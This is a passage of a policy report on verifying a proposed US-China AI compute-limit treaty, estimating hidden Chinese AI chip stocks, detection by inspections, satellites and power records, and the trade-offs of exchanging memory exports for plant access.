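| Inspections with 1 percent error | 2026 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 20 years |
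| Inspections with 1 percent error | 2028 | 15,000 | 21,000 | 18 months |
| Inspections with 1 percent error | 2030 | 50,000 | 91,000 | 4 months |

The figures for no access are upper limits, because China would want most of its chips for ordinary work and could not hide all of them without its own companies noticing the shortage. The times in the last column are the shortest possible, because no single training run would use every chip a country has.

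Inspections would become less protective over time even if they stayed equally accurate. An error of 1 percent hides very little in 2026 because China makes very little. By 2030, production missed through the same error could supply a run of 10²⁷ operations in about four months. The hidden amount would stay constant only if inspectors cut their error as fast as production grew, or if the treaty limited production.

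Inspectors could reduce the counting error by adding up their counts over longer periods. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error in a year's total is about 0.3 percent instead of 1 percent. In 2028 that would leave room to hide about 4,300 H100-equivalents instead of 15,000. But a badly calibrated counter makes the same error every month, so this would work only if inspectors regularly tested or replaced the instruments.

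With declarations but no inspections, China may also be able to hide less in 2030 than the table shows. Once CXMT's yields settle at a high level, China could no longer believably report a yield of 20 percent. It would have to omit a production line from its declarations instead, which suppliers or intelligence agencies might notice.

Doubling the assumed failure rate to 20 percent a year would reduce the 2030 stocks by only about 7 percent, because most of the chips would be new. The results depend much more on the production estimate. If China produced 15 million H100-equivalents in 2030, the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range, every 2030 stock in the table would more than double.

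The table omits two other sources of hidden chips. Huawei's 950PR, which probably uses slower Chinese memory, would add about 380,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 alone if inspectors had no access to the plants. China also has foreign chips, which Chinese plants' records would not show. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

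If a tenth of those smuggled chips failed each year, about 390,000 H100-equivalents would still work at the end of 2030. That is more than four times what inspectors with a 1 percent error would have missed at Chinese plants by then. Many of the smuggled chips probably belong to companies that would declare them. But plant inspections can't find the rest, so a large hidden stock could still exist on a treaty's first day, even if inspectors had perfect access to CXMT.

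### Small in a race, large under a freeze

Without a treaty, an American government assessing Chinese competition could reasonably ignore the chips China can make with its own HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia could make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about a hundred times as many as Huawei could make with Chinese HBM. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's.

The same number of hidden chips would matter more under a treaty than without one. If everyone else stops at 10²⁴ operations per training run, Nvidia's customers can't use its chips to train larger models, because those chips are in monitored data centres. A hidden project with 10,000 H100-equivalents could then train a model with a hundred times as many operations as anyone who obeyed the treaty, and nobody could legally respond until they had found the hidden chips.

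The time available to respond depends on the size of the hidden project. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that starts six months behind and secretly keeps developing AI while the leader pauses. The country advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, and it slows down as it gets closer because there is less left to copy. In the paper's example, it catches up in 12 months. If it has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

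The model also gives a rough estimate of how much inspections would help. Gan assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of computing power. If the domestic channel were China's only source of chips, a project with 1 percent of them would do its own research a tenth as fast as one with all of them, and a project with a third would go 58 percent as fast. Inspections would therefore slow a secret project to about a sixth of the speed it could reach under declarations alone, though some risk would remain. Gan's numbers are illustrative and do not estimate either country's real position, so the comparison between cases is more useful than the number of months.

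There is a good argument that a small hidden project would not be decisive even under a freeze. Models that exist when the treaty begins would remain, so a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations would give China an advantage only if it produced something better. The project would also need skilled people. Scher and colleagues think probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide could contribute to frontier AI research, so intelligence agencies could watch for those who disappear from public work.

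But training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If secret research continued at that pace for four years, a training run of 10²⁶ operations could match one of about 8 × 10²⁷ with the original methods. The draft would also ban such research. Whether 10,000 hidden chips remained a minor problem or became a serious threat would depend on how well that ban worked.

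Hidden chips could also run existing models instead of training new ones. In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that AI models did not obviously seem capable of speeding up dangerous research much, but warned that this would change. Once models can do much of the work of AI researchers, those running on a hidden cluster could develop better methods without ever breaking the training limit. Copies of a model can work in different buildings with little communication between them.

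The freeze could also last a long time. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Over a period that long, even small yearly additions of unmonitored compute would accumulate.

Whether China's domestic production is minor or decisive depends on what a government is planning for. A government that expects an open race can rely on Epoch AI's comparison with Nvidia, by which domestic production is minor. If it is negotiating a freeze, it should instead compare the hidden stock with the treaty's limits, and by that measure even the 2026 output is large.

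### Finding the data centres instead

If treaty partners could not count the chips at the factory, they could try to find the data centres running them, most obviously by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10-megawatt threshold on a classifier that detected every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

The ten-megawatt threshold is enough power for between 6,000 and 8,000 H100s, depending on how much each one needs. According to Scher and Thiergart, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. Parshall puts the figure at about 1.6 kilowatts, including cooling.

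Huawei's chips are easier to find than Nvidia's because they need more power for the same work. If a 950DT needed as much electricity as an H100, 10 megawatts would run only about 3,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips. A country that wanted to hide a cluster would do better to build it with Nvidia chips and put its Huawei chips in declared data centres. Parshall calculates that an air-cooled server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips provides about 18 H100-equivalents for about 18 kilowatts, while 16 H100s need about 26 kilowatts.

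China could avoid satellite detection anyway by dividing the chips among sites. Five sites with 2,000 H100-equivalents each would need roughly 3 megawatts apiece with H100s, or about 6.5 megawatts with Huawei's chips on the same assumption, both below 10 megawatts.

Splitting a training run across sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange results constantly. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model and share its updates only occasionally. Parshall finds that these methods add very little to the total computation unless there are many sites with limited memory and slow connections.

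The draft treaty's limit on memory would make it harder to split a project across unmonitored sites using Huawei's chips, because each site could have only thirteen 950DTs, equal to about 6.6 H100s in computing power. A project with 10,000 H100-equivalents would then need about 1,500 sites, compared with 625 if it used H100s. A government that had decided to break the treaty could ignore the limit and build larger sites, but any site that inspectors found would then be a violation.

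Electricity records offer another way to search. A site with 16 H100s uses about as much power as 20 American homes, day and night, while most businesses use much less when they are closed. Parshall concludes that utilities could easily spot such a site if it had its own meter.

There is a precedent in Canada. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. The utility, BC Hydro, located the growers by comparing the power it sent down each line with the power recorded by customers' meters. Parshall estimates there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts, similar to a small AI cluster. BC Hydro eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

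An AI cluster behind the meter of a large factory would be harder to notice. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the cluster, and estimates that about 235,000 American sites could hide 16 H100s. The table shows how many random inspections a year would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one cluster within two years. The first row extends Parshall's method to the draft treaty's limit.

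| Size of the secret run | Sites with 16 H100s | Random inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 1 | 112,000 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 13 | 24,000 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 131 | 2,600 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 1,313 | 270 |

The American workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so a large government programme could carry out the number of inspections in each of the lower three rows. The largest runs are the easiest to catch because they need so many sites. If the small clusters were all inside much larger factories, catching a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 6,700 inspections a year, and catching a run of 10²⁵ would take about 40,000.

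These results would not apply well to China. Parshall uses American buildings and assumes that the inspector can trust the meters, which makes sense when a government is looking for chips hidden by a private company. But if the Chinese government were hiding the chips, it could alter the electricity records before anyone else saw them. It could also put the chips on military bases or give them their own power supply, which Parshall leaves out. Scher and Thiergart note that some naval reactors produce up to a few hundred megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 H100s.

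An inspector who found one small site might not have found a violation, because the draft allows an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s as long as it is not used with others to get around the limits. To prove that 131 legal-looking clusters were parts of one training run, inspectors would have to examine their network connections or find out what the chips were computing. Parshall counts finding a single site as success, which is reasonable only if that site leads inspectors to the rest.

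A project spread across many sites may be most vulnerable to leaks from the people who work on it. At one repair visit a year for every 16 chips, a project with 20,000 Huawei chips would need about 1,250 visits a year. Each site would also need electricians, network engineers and building staff, and any of these workers or the repair technicians could reveal the project. A single large site on a military base would need fewer outsiders but would be easier to find by satellite.

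Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a country actively conceals its data centres, others can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. That is 1 to 10 percent of a year's output from a channel that makes 1 million a year. Inspectors at the plants could detect smaller quantities, so searching for data centres is most useful for checking the inspectors' findings and looking for chips made before the treaty.

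### If China leaves openly

China could also obey every rule, let inspectors count every chip, and then withdraw from the treaty. Counting would not prevent this, because the chips would be legal until China withdrew. The danger would come from how many chips China already had and how quickly its plants could make more.

In the first weeks, the stock of existing chips would matter most. If China had kept all its chips with Chinese HBM in declared data centres until the end of 2028, it would have about 2.1 million H100-equivalents ready to use. The draft's main protection is that these chips would be in a limited number of known places. Scher and colleagues argue that other countries could more easily watch and disable them there, and also suggest adding ways to switch chips off remotely.

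The plants would matter more as the months passed, because they could replace whatever others had disabled. At the 2028 rate, they would make about 125,000 H100-equivalents a month. For the first five months, all the memory for these chips could come from wafers China had started before leaving the treaty. One month's output could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about three months, and China could install the chips anywhere.

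To address this risk, paragraph 7 of Article VI lets the treaty's Executive Council limit how many AI chips each year's production may add, so that countries can replace old chips and expand a little for approved uses without building up a stockpile. Suppose a cap held China to 500,000 H100-equivalents a year, a third of what its plants could make in 2028. The table shows how long China would need to make another million H100-equivalents after withdrawing from the treaty.

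| Situation at withdrawal | Months to make 1 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| No cap | 8 |
| Cap, with the unused machines still in place | 11 |
| Cap, with the unused machines removed | 24 |

The middle case assumes that China starts more wafers on the day it leaves the treaty and gets the extra chips five months later. A cap on output alone would therefore gain only about three months. The paragraph's stated purpose is to prevent excess production capacity, but it gives the council power only over annual production. To get the full benefit, the parties would also have to limit the number of stacking and packaging machines, or seal any that a plant does not need.

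A cap would do more to limit the stock. Without one, China would add computing power equal to 1.5 million H100s in 2028, and could use all of it for forbidden training after leaving the treaty. With the cap, it would add the equivalent of 500,000.

Gan's model gives another reason to limit production. Computing power in the model doubles every six months even while both countries obey the pause, because they keep building data centres. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it started two years in. In Gan's example, deterring a secret advance costs more than cooperation is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes cooperation unworkable from the start.

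China's domestic channel would grow at nearly the rate Gan assumes. Its output would rise from 157,000 H100-equivalents a year in 2026 to 1.5 million in 2028, doubling about every seven months. A cap that slowed this growth would give treaty partners more time to react later in the pause. The pause in *AI 2040* lasts five years, longer than cooperation lasts in any of these examples.

If China withdrew openly instead of producing chips in secret, the United States and its allies would be free to resume their own work, and if their factories were still running, they would make far more chips than China. Epoch AI's comparison with Nvidia would apply again. That makes open withdrawal less attractive as a way to win a race, though it would still end the freeze. Withdrawal would be more attractive if the treaty had closed allied plants while Chinese ones kept running, so a cap would have to apply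 to both sides.

Either side could also use its veto in the Executive Council to prevent a cap from ever taking effect. Negotiators could avoid this by writing the first cap into the treaty.

Scher and colleagues considered going further and banning all new AI chips. They say that if countries also dismantled their existing chips and plants, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They decided against this because the world would lose the benefits of permitted AI, and because they think tracking chips is feasible. Even the draft's narrower halt, for plants that nobody can monitor, would need checking. CXMT would go on making ordinary DRAM at the same sites, so someone would have to confirm that the machines for stacking it into HBM were idle.

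## Why would China accept inspection, and what would it want in return?

China might accept inspection if it could inspect American, South Korean and Taiwanese plants on the same terms, if Washington eased its export controls on memory, and if inspectors' findings could not lead to new sanctions. No such deal is close. By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments were discussing AI incidents and trade, but had not announced any talks on counting chips or inspecting the plants that make them.

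### Where the talks stand

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They reached their main agreement on AI in September. The two countries will discuss the technology's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). It is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

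The September agreement did not settle the dispute over chips. According to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House's summary of the results covered tariffs on $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction, Chinese coal imports and the supply of rare earths. The article does not mention memory or export controls.

The dispute worsened in November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when Washington announced that data centres anywhere in the world would need an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. The Chinese foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

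The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump told NBC that both sides favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes AI chips and export controls as still in dispute.

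Washington may be as large an obstacle to a compute treaty as Beijing. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's position is easier to reconcile with a treaty, but supporting coordination is a much smaller step than letting foreign inspectors into CXMT.

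Negotiators who wanted to trade memory for access to plants would not need a new forum. China's commerce ministry says the first AI dialogue took place within the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent, who leads those consultations for the United States, also worked on the incident channel. The plans for the dialogue are modest so far. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides will share methods for testing AI models.

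### Why China might refuse

The declarations a treaty partner needs would also help someone design export controls. A list of every stacking machine at CXMT, with its maker and location, would show which foreign tools the company depends on most. Washington could then restrict those tools or their spare parts.

China has reason to expect that the United States would use inspection findings to tighten export restrictions. The United States put Huawei on its Entity List, the main American export blacklist, in 2019, and added SMIC and SJ Semiconductor in 2020 and YMTC in 2022. If inspectors confirmed that SJ Semiconductor's unnamed main customer was Huawei, Washington could have a reason to tighten its restrictions on SJ Semiconductor.

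*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials have openly described AI talks as a source of intelligence on China's advances and vulnerabilities. Inspections would offer much more. There is also a precedent for misuse, since The Washington Post reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

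China would probably demand that inspectors work for an international body and that no government use their findings for export controls. The second condition would be hard to enforce, because if Washington restricted a tool a year after inspectors saw it, China could not easily prove that the inspection had led to the restriction.

Inspectors would also learn information that CXMT's competitors want. Sealed counters and limited access could protect most process details, but not the yield. CXMT is a listed company that does not publish its HBM yields, so each monthly report to inspectors could contain information that would move its share price. A treaty would need rules against trading on that information.

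China has also long argued that a weaker power should not have to accept the same limits as a stronger one. In August 2025, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said it was neither reasonable nor realistic to ask China to join nuclear disarmament talks with the United States and Russia, whose arsenals are much larger. Chinese negotiators could make the same argument about computing power. They could also see some value in keeping their chip stock uncertain, because governments that cannot count China's chips may overestimate how many it has.

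### What China would gain

China's best reason to accept inspections is that it has more to fear from hidden American chips than the United States has from hidden Chinese ones. If inspectors missed 1 percent of what Nvidia and China's domestic channel could make in 2028, the United States could hide almost 1 million H100-equivalents and China only 15,000.

Matching plant inspections would give China less assurance than the United States. To limit hidden American chips to 15,000 H100-equivalents as well, inspectors would have to account for Nvidia's output to within about 0.015 percent, and counting dies and scrap is nowhere near that accurate. In addition to the inspections, China would have good reason to ask for measures such as a low cap on American chip production or regular visits to American data centres.

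The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would halt unmonitored production, which gives China another reason to accept inspection. If CXMT and SJ Semiconductor stayed closed to inspectors, China would have to stop making AI chips with their parts while monitored plants in South Korea and Taiwan kept working. China could not use its veto to make the United States accept a plant as monitored.

Reciprocal inspections would cause problems for American allies. SK Hynix's HBM yields are much higher than CXMT's, so a Chinese inspector would have more to learn at SK Hynix than a Korean inspector would at CXMT. The South Korean government would also have to agree to inspections, and Washington might have to offer it something in return.

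Taiwan is even more difficult because Beijing claims the island and would not want to treat it as a separate party to a treaty. A workable precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has inspected nuclear facilities in Taiwan for decades even though Taiwan lost its place in the agency in the early 1970s. Inspectors from third countries could visit TSMC's plants under a similar arrangement, without Chinese officials entering them.

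### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Chinese officials have said much more about AI safety in general than about how to verify an agreement. Xinhua's report on the September agreement mentions only the dialogue and the incident channel. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, supports international cooperation on AI risks but opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. That wording suggests China would bring up export controls in any negotiation about its plants.

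Some Chinese scientists have gone further. In September 2024, Chinese and Western researchers at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice called for more work on verification, including audits and mechanisms built into AI chips. The signatories included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. The Chinese signatories' support shows that verification is an acceptable subject for prominent researchers in China, but they do not speak for the government or for CXMT.

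Academic opinion on the talks is mixed. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' views on the May summit, is more doubtful about what the new channels will achieve. Neither is evidence that China would open its plants to inspectors.

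### Trading memory for access

Foreign HBM is the most obvious thing the United States could offer. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington they wanted looser export controls on HBM as part of a trade deal. American officials could license a fixed number of stacks without changing the export rule.

China may want memory more than finished chips. Bessent told CNBC in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, but that there was a "paucity of orders" because China was building its own chips. The H200 competes with Huawei's chips, while Korean memory stacks let Huawei make more chips of its own. CXMT would be less happy, since the foreign stacks would compete with its own.

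If Washington licensed 2 million 24-gigabyte HBM stacks in 2027, they would cost $720 million at the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI assumes for smuggled memory. Huawei could use them to make about 400,000 Ascend 950DTs, or roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents. The table compares this trade with the alternatives. It uses the earlier estimate that China could make 500,000 H100-equivalents with its own HBM that year, and it assumes that inspectors would miss 1 percent of all chips.

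| Arrangement in 2027 | Total H100-equivalents | Possibly hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, no inspection | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Inspection without imported memory | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 million stacks in return for inspection | 700,000 | 7,000 |
| The same, with CXMT making 2 million fewer stacks | 500,000 | 5,000 |

The trade in the third row would raise China's total by 40 percent but cut the amount it could hide by almost 99 percent. A government that wanted to win an open race would dislike this because the trade would help its rival. For a government that wanted a freeze, the trade would be good as long as China stayed in the treaty.

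If China left the treaty at the end of 2027 and used all the chips it had made that year for one forbidden training run of 10²⁷ operations, the imported memory would shorten the run from about 23 days to 17. That is a drawback, but a much smaller one than losing track of 500,000 H100-equivalents.

The option in the fourth row would avoid the increase by requiring CXMT to make one fewer stack for every one imported. China would probably reject this because it would slow the production China wants for self-sufficiency. China would also still have the idle stacking machines if it withdrew.

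Delivering the memory in instalments would be more practical. China has stockpiled foreign HBM before, so an annual quota without a delivery schedule could soon become another stockpile. If sellers delivered about 167,000 stacks a month, they could hold each shipment until inspectors had matched the previous one to finished chips. If China then expelled the inspectors, it would keep roughly one month's memory, enough for about 17,000 H100-equivalents.

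China is trying to escape reliance on a supply that Washington could stop in any month. But China can also withhold minerals. In late November, it extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony while keeping the option to retaliate over chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Linking the two supplies would let each side stop deliveries if the other broke the deal. The trade deal that Trump and Xi reached in October 2025 already covered both minerals and chips. In it, China promised to lift mineral controls and end retaliation against American chipmakers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

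Washington could also license Chinese companies to rent remote access to computing power abroad. The data centre's owner could cut them off if China left the treaty. China would gain no chips that it could later hide, which would help its treaty partners but make the offer less valuable to China.

Any of these offers would face opposition in the United States. Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, argued that the summit's success should depend partly on avoiding "strategic concessions". Critics would certainly call HBM sales a strategic concession. Supporters would have to show that access to Chinese plants was worth more than the extra chips China would gain. That is hard to argue while the American president opposes the kind of treaty that the access would support.

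### Do export controls slow China's production or speed it up?

How much Washington should ask in exchange for memory depends on what the export controls achieve. Supporters say the controls keep China's output small. SemiAnalysis estimates that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than five million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, over three times the total Ascend output that Epoch AI expects. The two estimates don't cover the same mix of chips, but they suggest that the memory shortage has prevented most of Huawei's potential output. Bessent says more broadly that China is probably "many years behind" in building its own chip supply chain, though he has an interest in presenting the policy as a success.

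Critics say the controls give Chinese companies customers they would not otherwise have. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had encouraged Chinese competitors. He was not neutral, since Nvidia was losing sales to those competitors. But CXMT's HBM supports the argument. Chinese chip designers are testing this memory despite its poor yields and weaker performance because they cannot easily buy anything better.

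SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will devote six times as many wafers to HBM at the end of 2026 as a year earlier. This doesn't prove the critics right, because the forecast assumes that Beijing will push the company to make more HBM. China was also pursuing self-sufficiency before the restrictions on memory. Reuters reported in May 2024, seven months before the restrictions were announced, that CXMT had developed sample HBM chips with the packaging company Tongfu.

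Both sides can be right, because export controls on memory and on chipmaking tools affect CXMT in opposite ways. Blocking sales of foreign HBM makes CXMT's stacks more valuable, while blocking etchers and other tools makes those stacks harder to produce. Washington could therefore allow some HBM sales to China while keeping its restrictions on tools. That would reduce demand for CXMT's HBM without helping the company add capacity, although Chinese toolmakers would still have a strong incentive to improve.

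The weak demand for H200s suggests that selling China more memory would not by itself persuade it to stop expanding its own production. Beijing now has a strategic reason to make its own parts even when it can buy better ones. The evidence that export controls reduce China's output in the short term is therefore stronger than the evidence that lifting them would slow the growth of that output in the long term.

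Washington's offer will also lose value as CXMT's production grows. Two million stacks equal about three to five months of CXMT's likely production at the end of 2026. By the end of 2027, CXMT could be making 1.7 million stacks a month, and two million would then equal about five weeks' production.
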